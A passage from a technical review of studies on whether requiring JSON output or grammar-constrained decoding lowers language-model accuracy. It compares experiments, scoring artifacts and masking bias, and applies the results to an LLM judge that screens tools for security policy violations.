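Kurt objected in *Say What You Mean* that the prompts were unequal. Kurt works for .txt, which sells structured-generation software, and so has a commercial interest in the answer, but anyone can check the objection against the recorded prompts. The prose prompt for the last-letters task specified how to lay out the answer, while a JSON-mode prompt for the same task specified only that the model "must use the tool", without naming a tool, mentioning JSON or listing the fields.

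Scoring was also a problem. Tam and colleagues used a second language model to extract the final answers. On one set of Llama's recorded prose replies, Kurt found an accuracy of 35% with a strict text pattern, 57% with the language model, and 61% with a more flexible pattern. A format experiment can therefore show a large difference in accuracy that comes only from how the answers were extracted.

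Kurt then reran the three reasoning tasks on Llama 3 8B with better prompts. Structured answers scored slightly higher on each: 78% against 77% on GSM8K, 77% against 73% on last letters, and 44% against 41% on the object task. The last-letters test has only 150 questions, so the four-point difference is about six answers and may be chance.

Kurt's last-letters result is also narrower than the headline suggests. A prompt that already asked for JSON scored 73% without schema enforcement and 77% with it. This shows that enforcement did no harm when the prompt was good and the reasoning field came first, but it doesn't show that asking for JSON did no harm. Kurt's prose prompt scored lower, at 66%, but it also gave the model different instructions.

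### Effects on base and instruction-tuned models

*The Hidden Cost of Structure* (Schall and de Melo, 2025) compared five base models, which have learned only to continue text, and six instruction-tuned models, which have had further training in following requests. All had between four and eight billion parameters. The study enforced a simple schema with one answer field and adapted the prompts to it.

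On SQuAD, a reading test in which the answer is a phrase from a passage, all six instruction-tuned models did worse in JSON, by 2.4 to 11.3 points. Of the five base models, Llama rose from 42.5% to 59.6% and Mistral from 64.7% to 71.5%, while the other three fell by 17 to 34 points. Schall and de Melo conclude that base models often benefit from constraints, but gains in two of five models are weak support for that. The scoring may also favour prose, because a reply counts as correct if it contains the right phrase anywhere, and a longer reply has more chances to contain it.

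Security judges are normally instruction-tuned, and they choose from fixed answers, so the results on MMLU are more relevant. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Schall and de Melo compared the probabilities a model gave the permitted answers with and without the opening of a JSON object before them. The model wrote no reasoning in either condition, much like a judge whose first meaningful token is a verdict.

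They describe classification as relatively stable under constraints, but all six instruction-tuned models scored lower after the JSON opening. Four lost one to four points, Phi-3 lost 12 and Llama lost 13. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, two models gained and four lost. At least in small models of that generation, a JSON wrapper can evidently change which of several fixed answers a model picks, even when it doesn't displace any reasoning.

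Adding a `thinking` field before the answer lowered accuracy on SQuAD for all 11 models, with Phi-3 dropping from 63.2% to 36.8%. SQuAD mostly requires finding a phrase, so there was little for reasoning to improve. Schall and de Melo also limited SQuAD replies to 64 tokens, and if that limit applied here, an explanation could have left too few tokens for the answer.

To find a mechanism, the researchers examined the questions that a model had answered correctly in prose but wrongly in JSON. The model was less confident in its first answer token when it answered in JSON. They infer that the grammar forces models away from the phrasing they would otherwise produce. Selecting only these cases weakens the inference, because a model is likely to be less confident on questions it gets wrong, whatever caused the error.

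### The format tax measured in pairs

Lee and colleagues designed *The Format Tax* to separate the effect of asking for a format from the effect of enforcing it. They tested six open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and four closed models available only through an interface. Each model answered in prose and in JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX. The prompts showed the required grammar, worked examples or both, and they ran each prompt with and without constrained decoding. They turned thinking off for the main comparison.

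The schemas put a reasoning field before the answer field, so the models could reason before answering. This removes the field-order fault that Tam and colleagues found in JSON mode. It also means the experiment did not test a schema like the one for log-summary, which has no space for reasoning.

There were three reasoning tests. MATH-500 has 500 competition problems with open answers. GPQA-Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. The version of ZebraLogic used here has 500 logic puzzles with two to six options each, and solving them requires combining clues about several people or objects. A judge that follows data through several functions to answer "yes" or "no" similarly takes several steps to reach a short answer.

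Lee and colleagues used McNemar's test to compare results on the same questions across conditions. The test counts only the questions on which two conditions give different results. Suppose requiring JSON on 500 questions turns 40 correct answers wrong and 15 wrong answers correct. Accuracy falls by five percentage points, and chance alone would split the 55 changes this unevenly about once in 1,000 times.

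Six models, three tests, four formats and two decoding methods give 144 comparisons with prose. Of these, 76 were statistically significant, and 72 of those were losses. If formats had no effect, about seven would have been significant by chance, with gains as common as losses. The last two columns of the table show the average change for JSON alone, in percentage points, calculated from the published results for the six models.

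| Test | Significant losses, all formats | Significant gains, all formats | JSON requested | JSON requested and enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 40 of 48 | 1 of 48 | −6.6 | −11.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 6 of 48 | 1 of 48 | −6.9 | −7.3 |
| ZebraLogic | 26 of 48 | 2 of 48 | −1.8 | −3.4 |

On average, requesting JSON lowered scores about as much on GPQA as on MATH-500, which doesn't support the idea that multiple-choice answers protect a model from the format tax. Few of the GPQA losses were significant, but the test has only 198 questions, which makes a loss of that size harder to distinguish from chance. One model, Nemotron 3 Nano, lost 14 points and accounts for part of the average GPQA loss.

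The average change on ZebraLogic is small because two models improved and four got worse. In prose, Nemotron tended to fill in a table before working through the clues, and the JSON reasoning field made it work through them in order. OLMo 3.1 32B guessed without any reasoning in 16% of its prose replies, and the required field prevented this too. Requiring JSON can therefore help a model that reasons badly in prose, and the measured loss from requiring it depends partly on how good the prose baseline is.

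Scoring errors could have inflated these losses, as they did in the earlier dispute. The average loss on MATH-500 was 10.1 points when fixed rules were used to extract answers. Lee and colleagues found that the rules missed correct answers wrapped in unfamiliar markup, so they had a language model compare each answer with the solution instead, and the loss fell to 6.6 points. On the multiple-choice tests, extraction only required finding a letter.

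They also tested writing by having the models produce LaTeX documents. Quality fell by a statistically significant amount in 36 of 40 comparisons, and it stayed lower when the markup was removed before grading. A judge that returns a fixed verdict doesn't need good prose, but a written rationale for a human reviewer could suffer.

### Closed models with almost no loss

Without constrained decoding, three newer closed models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4-nano, scored 1.2 to 2.5 points higher in structured formats than in prose, averaged over tests and formats. The older GPT-5-nano lost 5.2 points. Enforcing JSON did not change the results much. Claude gained 1.6 points on average and Grok gained 4.3, while GPT-5.4-nano ranged from a loss of 2.0 on GPQA to a gain of 4.4 on ZebraLogic.

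Other formats could still fail badly. With an enforced XML grammar, GPT-5.4-nano lost 59 points on MATH-500. It filled the answer field with placeholders, such as a statement that it would solve the problem by algebra. Lee and colleagues suspect that its training for structured output covered JSON and did not carry over to XML.

These results limit the case against JSON. Some models reason no worse when they must produce structured output, so the loss is not unavoidable. But the makers of closed models do not disclose enough to show whether format training, other training or size explains the difference, and four models are too few to establish how a typical current model behaves. A company that runs its judge on a small open-weight model for privacy or cost has more reason to expect a loss than one that uses a recent closed model.

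### Shorter answers and missing answers

Changes in reply length may help explain how a request for JSON could affect reasoning. In experiments by Lee and colleagues, which compared about 110,000 pairs of replies, 71% were shorter in the required format than in prose, and the median reply was 162 tokens shorter. Among questions that a model had answered correctly in prose, more than 40% were answered incorrectly in the required format where replies shortened or lengthened the most. The error rate was lowest where the length stayed about the same.

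This fits the idea that asking for a structured reply leads the model to skip steps, but doesn't prove it, because hard questions may produce both replies of unusual length and unstable answers. The models also sampled their tokens at random and gave only one reply per question, so some answers would have changed even between two prose runs.

Lee and colleagues gave credit for a correct answer even when the reply broke the format, but a security system's decision code can use only replies that are both valid and correct. Without enforcement, only 65.0% of replies to the JSON prompts were valid, and 56.4% were correct. With enforcement, 96.2% were valid and 54.3% were correct. If validity and correctness were independent, about 37% of replies would be usable without enforcement and 52% with it. Enforcement would then lower accuracy by two points but raise the share of usable replies by 15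 points, though a model that already produces valid JSON almost every time would gain much less.

### Separating the reasoning from the format

Showing the model the grammar, giving it worked examples or doing both left most of the loss from requiring a structured format in place. Two-pass generation worked better, as did letting the model think before a single structured reply. The table shows how many of 24 comparisons on each test changed significantly relative to an ordinary one-pass structured reply.

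| Test | Improved with two passes | Improved with thinking | Worsened with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 19 | 22 | 0 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 10 | 8 | 3 |
| ZebraLogic | 13 | 13 | 8 |
| Total, of 72 | 42 | 43 | 11 |

Two-pass generation raised accuracy by 6.8 points on average and lowered it in only two of the 72 comparisons. Thinking raised accuracy by 9.2 points but was less dependable, and most of its failures came on the logic puzzles. For a judge that must trace a chain of function calls, the ZebraLogic row is a better guide than the competition mathematics row.

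Thinking can improve an answer in any format, so not all of its benefit comes from recovering accuracy lost to the format requirement. For example, thinking raised Qwen3-8B's score on MATH-500 from 84.0% to 91.9% when it answered in prose. Comparing formats with thinking enabled gives more direct evidence. In most cases, one-pass structured replies scored within about three points of prose. The format request was still in the prompt, but the models had already reasoned by the time they began the JSON.

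On GPQA, five of the six open-weight models scored one to eight points higher after two-pass conversion than in their original prose. Conversion alone can't make a wrong answer right, so either the second call changed some answers or the scoring had missed correct answers in the prose. A second call that changes answers could help a security judge, but it could also turn a careful "yes, when parsing fails" into "no". Two-pass generation also roughly doubles the number of tokens.

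*The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) proposes a similar remedy, in which the model writes an unrestricted draft and constrained decoding then converts the draft to the required format.

### How masking can reverse a verdict

The main alternative explanation for the tax is the masking bias described earlier, which can be large enough to reverse a verdict. Suppose a judge may answer only "yes" or "no" to whether log-summary sends file contents outside the company. The model has found the crash report but tends to phrase the finding as "no, unless a line fails to parse". The probabilities below are invented.

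| First token | Model's probability | Chance that a valid reply follows | Probability with mask | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.78 |
| no | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.22 |
| anything else | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without the mask, the model would close the answer after "no" only 20% of the time and would otherwise add the qualification. The mask allows "no" as a first token and then allows only the closing quotation mark, so a system that picks the most likely legal token returns a plain "no". But without the mask, the model would produce the complete answer "yes" with probability 0.35 × 0.90 = 0.315 and the complete answer "no" with probability 0.45 × 0.20 = 0.09. Of the two valid answers, "yes" is 3.5 times as likely, so the mask has reversed the verdict.

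In *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) set out to correct this bias. Let $p$ stand for the model's probabilities without a mask, and let $c(x_{<t}, v)$ be the probability that the reply will turn out valid if the model chooses token $v$ and then continues freely. In the notation used earlier, the corrected probability is

$$q^*(v \mid x_{<t}) = \frac{p(v \mid x_{<t})\, c(x_{<t}, v)}{\sum_{w \in V} p(w \mid x_{<t})\, c(x_{<t}, w)}$$

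Park and colleagues call $c$ the expected future grammaticality. An ordinary mask sets it to 1 for every legal token, even when a valid ending is unlikely. In the example, the correct weights are 0.90 and 0.20, which give the last column of the table.

They show the effect on a real model with a deliberately awkward grammar. When prompted for a string of zeros and ones ending in 1, Mixtral-8x7B produced one about 90% of the time without the grammar. The grammar allowed any five-digit string starting with 1, but only 00000 if the string started with 0. The model was about equally likely to start with either digit, and after a 0 the grammar forced it to add four more zeros. Only 30% of the strings generated under the grammar ended in 1.

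Their algorithm, ASAp, learns the missing weights over repeated attempts. It generates a reply under the mask, records how much probability the mask removed, and lowers the weight of that path for the next attempt. The results converge on the corrected probabilities, but according to *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025), ASAp can take thousands of samples to start converging. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) reports that one sample under a full grammar for database queries took ASAp about 84 minutes, while a correction trained in advance took three to four seconds.

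A short questionnaire like the log-summary schema is an easier case because it permits only 27 combinations of answers. If the spacing is fixed, a program with access to token probabilities could calculate the model's probability for each complete reply and compare the results. This method would stop working once the schema included a free-text rationale.

Even an exact correction would only restore the model's relative probabilities for valid replies to the prompt it received. If that prompt's request for JSON has already led the model to reason less, the corrected probabilities will reflect the weaker reasoning.

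### Request or enforcement

Lee and colleagues attribute most of the performance loss to asking for a format. Asking lowered the open-weight models' scores by 3.9 points on average, and enforcing the format through token masking, with the prompt held fixed, lowered them by another 1.6. Of 72 combinations of model, test and format, 39 showed a significant effect. In 36 of those, the effect appeared with the request alone, and in the other three it appeared only with masking.

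Verma (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion in "The Format Tax Is the Decoder, Not the Request", a chapter of *Inference for Reasoning Models*. Verma tested three models on a 200-problem version of GSM8K, with five random seeds, in prose, with JSON requested, and with JSON enforced by a grammar. Enforcement lowered Qwen3-8B's score by 1.2 points, gpt-oss-20b's by 4.4 and Llama-3.1-8B's by 25.3. Requesting JSON without enforcing it raised the first two models' scores and lowered Llama's by 3.4 points.

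Both experiments included Qwen3-8B. The table shows Verma's GSM8K results beside Lee and colleagues' MATH-500 results for JSON, which are averaged over their three prompts. All results are with thinking off.

| Model and test | Prose | JSON requested | JSON requested and enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 90.9% | 95.1% | 93.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | 84.0% | 74.9% | 68.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b, GSM8K | 73.8% | 79.5% | 75.1% |
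| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 83.9% | 80.5% | 55.2% |
| SmolLM3-3B, MATH-500 | 67.4% | 55.5% | 44.6% |

Part of the disagreement comes from averaging. The 1.6-point figure for masking is an average across four formats and three tests. With JSON, masking lowered the six open-weight models' scores on MATH-500 by 4.3 points on average, and SmolLM3-3B's score by about 11. It lowered scores on the two multiple-choice tests by less than two points. Verma's experiment covered only mathematics, the subject where JSON masking lowered these models' scores the most.

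Requiring JSON may be especially harmful to reasoning in small models. In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) studied structured output from models meant for phones and other cheap hardware. According to *Repair, Not Improvement* (2026), enforcing a schema in models with fewer than three billion parameters made every reply valid but made the answers less accurate.

Averaging doesn't explain why Qwen3-8B scored nine points lower when asked for JSON in one experiment and four points higher in the other. One possible explanation is the difficulty of the problems. GSM8K problems need a few lines of arithmetic, so a somewhat shorter answer may be just as accurate, while skipping steps is more likely to cause errors on competition problems.

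Scoring may also affect the result. Elsewhere in the book, Verma applied three extraction rules to the same set of Qwen3-8B's GSM8K answers and got accuracies from 54.6% to 90.4%. A final answer is easier to find in a named JSON field than in prose, so asking for JSON could raise the measured score without improving the arithmetic. Verma had already caught one false result in this experiment. In the first run, thinking was on in the prose condition and most replies hit the length limit before reaching an answer, which looked like a 27-point format effect.

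The schema could explain Llama's loss. A model that is only asked for JSON can reason in prose first and add the JSON at the end, but a grammar that requires the output to start with a curly brace prevents this. If the schema has no reasoning field, or if the model fills in the answer before the reasoning, the model has to answer without first writing out its reasoning. Lee and colleagues cite a proof that models with a finite set of outputs and no reasoning tokens can solve fewer kinds of problem. Qwen lost little under the same schema, so the schema must have left some room to reason, but the two models may have used that room differently. Verma's chapter gives neither the prompt nor the schema, and the book's code and run records are not public.

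Another possible explanation is how Llama-3.1-8B handles masked tokens, and Lee and colleagues did not test that model. Kurt found no loss from enforcement on its predecessor, Llama 3 8B, with a schema that put reasoning first. This supports the schema as the explanation, although the models and prompts were not identical.

The effects of requesting JSON and enforcing it also depend on each other. Lee and colleagues left out a condition with masking and no format request because it produced incoherent text, but Schall and de Melo ran one on SQuAD. Phi-3 scored 72.8% in prose, 70.0% with an enforced schema and an ordinary prompt, and 63.2% with an enforced schema and a JSON prompt, so most of its loss came with the JSON prompt. With the schema enforced, the instruction-tuned OLMo instead scored higher with the JSON prompt (50.6%) than with the ordinary one (17.4%). How the loss divides between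 request and enforcement therefore varies by model.

A decisive experiment would run Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on the same problems from GSM8K and MATH-500, with published prompts and the same scoring. It would compare prose, requested JSON and enforced JSON, and repeat the prose condition to measure variation between runs. Each JSON condition would use two schemas, one with a reasoning field before the answer and one with only an answer. If Llama lost 25 points only under the answer-only schema, the missing reasoning would be the cause. If it lost as much under both, researchers could correct for the mask's bias and see whether the loss disappeared. If requesting JSON hurt Qwen on MATH-500 but not on GSM8K, task difficulty would explain much of the conflict.

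The same design would work for security judgements, using tools whose status is already known, but the test set would have to be large. Among the 50 forbidden tools in the earlier example, a four-point fall in recall is two extra misses. Reliably detecting a fall of that size would take several hundred forbidden tools.

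## The case that the format itself does little harm

Some researchers accept that models sometimes do worse when they must answer in JSON, but doubt that JSON is the reason. One view is that the format usually has no effect on the answer. Another is that JSON makes answers worse only when the problem and the schema together are too difficult for the model. The two views lead to different predictions for a judge that has to trace data through a long program.

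None of the experiments behind these views measured security judgements. The closest task asked models whether a piece of code would compile.

### Format and instruction as separate causes

*Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) varied both the output format and the instruction. It compared prose with JSON, XML and YAML. The standard instruction told GPT-4o to act as a suitable expert, such as a mathematics teacher, and four alternatives told it to approach the problem as a chef, a detective, a judge or an artist. Each structured format had a reasoning field followed by an answer field, and the prose prompt asked for the same two things. The prompt requested the format, but nothing enforced it.

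They then worked out which of five causal structures fitted the results for each task and format:

| Structure | Does the instruction affect the answers? | Does the format affect the answers? |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | No | No |
| Single cause from instruction | Yes | No |
| Single cause from format | No | Yes |
| Collider without m-bias | Yes | Yes |
| Collider with m-bias | Yes | Yes, and the two are linked among answers with the same outcome |

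A collider is an outcome with two causes. Suppose JSON caused errors only when the model played a chef. JSON and the chef persona would then appear together unusually often among the wrong answers. This kind of association, called M-bias, would arise even though the researchers had paired every persona with every format equally often.

Yuan and colleagues tested whether format has an effect by comparing prose and structured answers to the same questions. They ran McNemar's test once for each of the five instructions and combined the p-values. Because they set the format themselves, any real difference would be caused by the format. But when they report independence, they mean only that neither the format nor the instruction had a statistically significant effect. The table shows GPT-4o's results for JSON, averaged over the five instructions.

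| Task | Prose | JSON | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 95.4% | 95.1% | 0.62 |
| Joining the last letters of words | 94.0% | 95.6% | 0.39 |
| Rearranging the last letters into a word | 88.6% | 87.5% | 0.25 |
| Tracking seven objects through swaps | 99.2% | 96.5% | 0.03 |
| Checking facts about a loan applicant | 69.3% | 70.0% | 0.58 |
| Checking inferences about a loan applicant | 48.4% | 49.5% | 0.25 |
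| Diagnosing mobile networks | 25.0% | 33.0% | 0.18 |
| Judging whether code compiles | 83.1% | 82.6% | 0.78 |

Format had no causal effect in 43 of 48 scenarios, which is the study's headline result. The 48 scenarios are 24 settings (eight tasks in three formats), each counted twice, at significance levels of 5% and 10%. Format had a significant effect in two settings at the 5% level and three at the 10% level. If format never mattered, chance would produce about one at the 5% level and two at the 10% level. One of the two effects at the 5% level was a gain, since YAML raised the last-letters score to 97.7%.

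Requesting JSON through a function call again had only one significant effect, a gain on the last-letters task. The function had arguments for both reasoning and the answer, so GPT-4o could work through the problem inside the call.

### How much a null result rules out

A test can miss a real effect if it has too few questions. Suppose switching to JSON changes whether the model is right on one question in ten, with about as many gains as losses. The table shows the resulting 95% margin of error on the difference in accuracy for a single persona. Combining five personas narrows the margin only somewhat, because they all answer the same questions.

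| Task | Questions | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing mobile networks | 40 | about 10 points |
| Judging whether code compiles | 200 | about 4 points |
| Either loan-applicant task | 1,782 | about 1.5 points |

The network task therefore provides almost no evidence about a moderate loss of accuracy. GPT-4o also scored 25% on it in prose, the score expected from guessing on four-option questions like the published example, and a model scoring at that level has little accuracy to lose. The inference-checking task has the same problem, since GPT-4o did no better than chance on its yes-or-no questions.

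The task of checking facts about a loan applicant gives the best evidence that JSON did no harm. The model read a list of facts and answered "yes" or "no" to whether they supported a statement, much as a security judge applies a rule to evidence. The task had 1,782 questions and the model scored slightly higher in JSON, so a loss of more than about one point is unlikely under the assumption above. The compilation task is closer in subject to security policy, but its result doesn't rule out a loss of four or five points, which would matter to a company trying to catch forbidden tools.

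To show that the format has no effect, Yuan and colleagues would have needed a different test. They would have had to name the largest loss they considered harmless, say two points, and show that the whole margin of error fell within that limit. Their results support the narrower conclusion that large losses were rare for GPT-4o with a two-field schema.

That conclusion doesn't extend to every later model. GPT-4.1, GPT-4o's successor, fell from 98.5% to 85.9% on the object-tracking task when asked for JSON. OpenAI's o3, which reasons before its visible answer, scored 98.8% in prose and 100% in JSON, and format had no significant effect on its other results. But the researchers ran o3 on only three tasks. One was the network task, which has only 40 questions, and o3's object-tracking score was already nearly perfect in prose. The result is consistent with the earlier finding that thinking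 removes most of the accuracy loss caused by format constraints, but it adds little evidence for it.

Smaller models were more sensitive to format. On GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B scored 84.1% in prose and 60.3% in JSON, even though Yuan and colleagues excluded questions where it failed to produce valid JSON. Verma attributed most of this model's loss on GSM8K to enforcement, but enforcement can't explain the 24-point loss here because Yuan and colleagues used none. Their chef and artist personas may have contributed to it.

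Excluding malformed replies can also hide a problem. Phi-3.5-mini's score fell by three points when only valid replies counted, and by 17 when every malformed reply counted as wrong. In a security system, the larger drop would mean fewer usable verdicts.

### When the format takes up spare capacity

Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, argues that the harm a format does to a model's performance depends on how much capacity the model has left after the demands of the task itself. A model with plenty left can fill in a long form while solving a problem, but one near its limit makes mistakes or runs out of space.

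The main experiment used 100 problems from MATH-Hard, the hardest level of a set of competition math problems. A plain prompt of 82 characters instructed the model to think step by step. A JSON prompt of 1,774 characters instructed it to restate the problem, list known and unknown values, describe its approach, give each step and check the result. The two prompts therefore differed in content and length as well as format.

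Fan added a detailed-prose control to separate these differences. Its 1,280-character prompt specified the same analysis under headings but allowed ordinary text. The gap between plain and detailed prose measures the effect of the extra instructions, and the gap between detailed prose and JSON measures the effect of the format. Scores are averages over three runs.

| Model | Plain prose | Detailed prose | JSON |
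|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |

By this measure, the extra instructions lowered Haiku's score by eight points and the format lowered it by another 28. The control requested the same information, but it didn't match the number of tokens needed to supply it. Each step in the JSON schema had seven fields, so a ten-step solution needed 70 values for the steps alone, each with a field name.

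Under the original output limit of 2,048 tokens, 49% of Haiku's JSON replies reached the limit. When Fan raised it to 8,192, truncation fell to 2% and accuracy rose to 84.0%. That is higher than the detailed-prose score under the original limit, so most of the apparent format effect on Haiku came from truncation. To estimate the remaining effect fairly, the prose control would also need to be run under the larger limit.

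Verma found a similar effect without changing the format. Qwen3-8B scored 51.6% on GSM8K with a limit of 256 tokens and 92.0% with a limit of 512.

Truncation is less dangerous to a security system than it looks from these scores. Fan's program looked for the final answer in the JSON and, if it couldn't parse the JSON, took the last number in the reply. Of Haiku's 49 truncated replies, 45 counted as wrong. Under the log-summary contract, all 49 would have gone to a person, which would have lowered coverage but not let forbidden tools through.

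None of GPT-4o-mini's replies, however, reached the original limit, and a limit four times as large raised its JSON score only from 34% to 36%. Fan attributes the low score to tracking brackets, field names and types, which competes with the mathematics. Among 81 answers that three models got right in plain prose and wrong in JSON, Fan classified 37% as omitted reasoning, 27% as arithmetic errors and 26% as a wrong approach. These failures fit the explanation only loosely, because the categories describe the errors without showing that the syntax caused them.

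Spare capacity is also hard to measure independently. Sonnet and Haiku scored almost the same in plain prose, so accuracy on the task can't explain why only Haiku's score fell under the format constraint. Fan points to efficiency, since on 77 problems that both models solved, Sonnet used a median of 94 tokens and Haiku used 665. But token use may be better at predicting which model will hit a length limit than at predicting whether reasoning and syntax compete.

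The strongest evidence that models with lower capacity tend to lose more from JSON comes from 16 combinations of model and task. Fan estimated each model's capacity from its prose accuracy on the other hard tasks. The rank correlation was moderate, at 0.50, and was based on only four models.

### Longer schemas and narrower interfaces

Fan also varied the length of the JSON prompt on the same problems. The light version asked for a reasoning string and an answer, the medium version asked for an approach and a list of steps, and the heavy version was the full form.

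| Model | Plain prose | Light | Medium | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.3% | 95.7% | 93.7% | 93.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86.0% | 90.3% | 86.0% | 55.3% |
| GPT-4o | 56.3% | 58.7% | 54.3% | 42.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59.0% | 58.3% | 47.1% | 36.3% |

No model lost more than a point with the light schema, even on hard mathematics. The medium prompt was only 60 characters longer, but GPT-4o-mini lost another 11 points with it. Length, nesting and the number of fields increased together, so the experiment can't show which of them caused the drop.

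Sonnet's result with the heavy schema is much less reliable than it appears in the table. Two later reruns scored 60% and 63%, while its scores in the other conditions stayed stable. Fan attributes the drop to changes in the service that runs the model. Even if Fan is right, a company using the same service would have received the worse answers, and a change that affected only the heavy schema would be a format problem. The claim that long schemas don't affect strong models therefore depends on results that Fan could not reproduce.

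The way a developer obtains JSON also made a difference. Fan compared four methods with GPT-4o-mini on the hard problems:

| Method | Accuracy | Median tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prose | 60% | 752 |
| JSON mode, with no schema | 51% | 436 |
| Heavy schema in the prompt | 34% | 852 |
| Forced function call | 10% | 328 |

The nine-point loss in JSON mode was not statistically significant. Replies to the heavy schema were longer than the prose replies but much less accurate, so shorter replies can't explain every loss. Fan attributes the collapse in accuracy under forced function calling to the lack of any reasoning before the arguments. When the function call was optional, GPT-4o-mini made it on only eight of 100 problems and scored 57%.

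Fan recovered most of the loss by asking models to solve the problem in prose first and then put the solution into JSON in the same reply. Haiku's score rose from 54.3% to 82.0%, GPT-4o-mini's from 37.4% to 56.7%, and GPT-4o's from 42.0% to 58.3%, above its plain-prose score.

The delayed version also used a much simpler schema than the heavy one. Haiku and GPT-4o-mini both scored slightly higher with the light schema and no delay, at 90.3% and 58.3%, than with the delayed version. Fan ran these tests at different times, so the small differences mean little, but the simpler schema may account for much of the recovery attributed to reasoning first.

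Fan then tested a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.7, on 133 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. It scored 96.2% in prose and 91.0% in JSON. It solved ten problems only in prose and three only in JSON, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 9% of the time. With thinking on, the gap narrowed from 5.3 points to 2.3. Opus also scored four points lower in JSON on graduate-level science questions. Pooling the two sets gave a significant result, but Fan chose that analysis after seeing the data, and the result was no longer significant when a third, much harder set was added. These tests suggest that JSON may also hurt strong models, but they don't establish that it does.

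### Two opposite results for Haiku 4.5

Lee and colleagues also tested Haiku 4.5 on competition mathematics with thinking off, and found that JSON slightly raised its accuracy. The two experiments differed in several ways:

| | Lee and colleagues | Fan |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | 500, of mixed difficulty | 100, all from the hardest level |
| Prose accuracy | 91.8% | 88.7% |
| JSON fields | Reasoning and answer | Seven sections, most with nested fields |
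| Output limit | 8,192 tokens | 2,048 tokens |
| Scoring | A model compared the answer with the solution | A program extracted a number |
| Change when JSON was requested | +1.1 points | −36.2 points |

Fan's other tests changed some of these conditions one at a time. When Fan kept the hard problems but used a reasoning field and an answer field, as Lee and colleagues did, Haiku scored four points higher than in prose, so hard problems alone didn't cause the loss. When Fan kept the hard problems and the heavy schema but raised the output limit to 8,192 tokens, the loss shrank to 4.7 points. On GSM8K, where solutions are short, Haiku scored 96.0% both in prose and with the heavy schema.

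The large loss required long solutions, a long form and a tight limit together, and removing any one of them eliminated most or all of it. The remaining 4.7-point loss could reflect the heavy schema or ordinary variation between runs. Scoring is unlikely to explain much, since Fan's program recovered nearly all the lost accuracy once the replies had room to finish.

The two experiments gave consistent results for Haiku when the schema was simple and the model had enough space to answer. They don't settle how the format affects GPT-4o-mini, which lost accuracy without running out of space, because Lee and colleagues did not test that model.

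### When a mask can only help

A mathematical argument supports a narrower claim, that enforcing a format does no harm once the prompt has asked for it. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, hold the prompt and the reasoning fixed and consider only the final answer. Let $Y^*$ be the correct answer, and let $Z_t$ be the total probability that the model gives to legal tokens at step $t$ on the way to it. If the format permits $Y^*$, its probability under the mask is

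$$q(Y^*) = \frac{p(Y^*)}{\prod_t Z_t} \geq p(Y^*)$$

The inequality holds because no $Z_t$ can exceed 1.

This is consistent with the earlier example in which a mask reversed a verdict. The mask raised the probability of the correct "yes" from 0.315 to 0.315/(0.80 × 0.90), or about 0.44, as the inequality requires, but it raised the probability of the wrong "no" much more, from 0.09 to 0.56.

The two calculations differ because the proof counts a malformed reply and a wrong answer as equal failures, while the log-summary contract sends only the malformed reply to a person. A mask can therefore raise both accuracy and the number of false allows, because it turns replies that would have gone to review into verdicts.

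The proof also leaves out any effect of the mask on reasoning, which may explain Llama's loss in Verma's test.

In experiments on open-weight models, Nguyen and colleagues found that enforcing the output format maintained or improved accuracy when the prompt and format stayed the same. On the last-letters task, for example, Qwen3.5-9B reasoned freely and then answered in JSON. Enforcing the format in that second step raised its score from 89.6% to 91.6%. Restricting the possible answers helped more than enforcing JSON syntax, with gains of up to 17.4 points.

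Those restrictions revealed something about the solution, such as that it had exactly four letters, whereas a list of "yes", "no" and "insufficient evidence" gives no such hint because every permitted answer is plausible. Most of the gain for a security judge should be in coverage.

### Evidence from newer models

A limited search found no test of how format affects accuracy in models released in the second half of 2026. Two studies from that period tested somewhat older models and measured something else.

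*Ask, Relax, or Act?* (2026) gave Gemini 3.1 Pro 2,160 problems about reasoning from preferences. Stating the JSON requirements explicitly raised accuracy from 92.1% to 95.8%, and also asking for evidence raised it to 97.0%. Nearly all the replies to the original prompt could also be parsed, so the comparison appears to be between different output instructions, not between JSON and prose. It still shows that a recent model can meet more demanding output requirements without losing accuracy.

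Parikh (2026), in *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models*, asked models to name things such as a tree or a colour, with and without a request for JSON. The models included Claude Fable 5 and versions of GPT-5.6. The most common answer to "Pick a word" made up 41% of replies without the request and 64% with it. Fable 5 never chose "cerulean" as its colour in ordinary chat, but chose it every time in JSON. Enforcing the schema had almost no effect beyond that of asking for JSON.

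These questions have no wrong answers, so the experiment doesn't measure a format tax. It does show that asking for JSON can still change what a recent model chooses when several answers are acceptable. A policy question with clear evidence has only one acceptable answer. If the rule is vague, as with a company-owned server in a commercial data centre, the format could influence the model's answer, but nobody has tested this.

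### Predictions for easy and hard policy questions

Suppose one line of a short script downloads a program and another runs it. The question "Does the tool download code and run it?" has three permitted answers, and the evidence is in the script. If format has no effect, requiring JSON won't change the verdict. Fan's account leads to the same prediction, because nearly any current model should have capacity to spare. The loan-applicant results also support that prediction, since those questions too asked for a short judgement about facts in the prompt.

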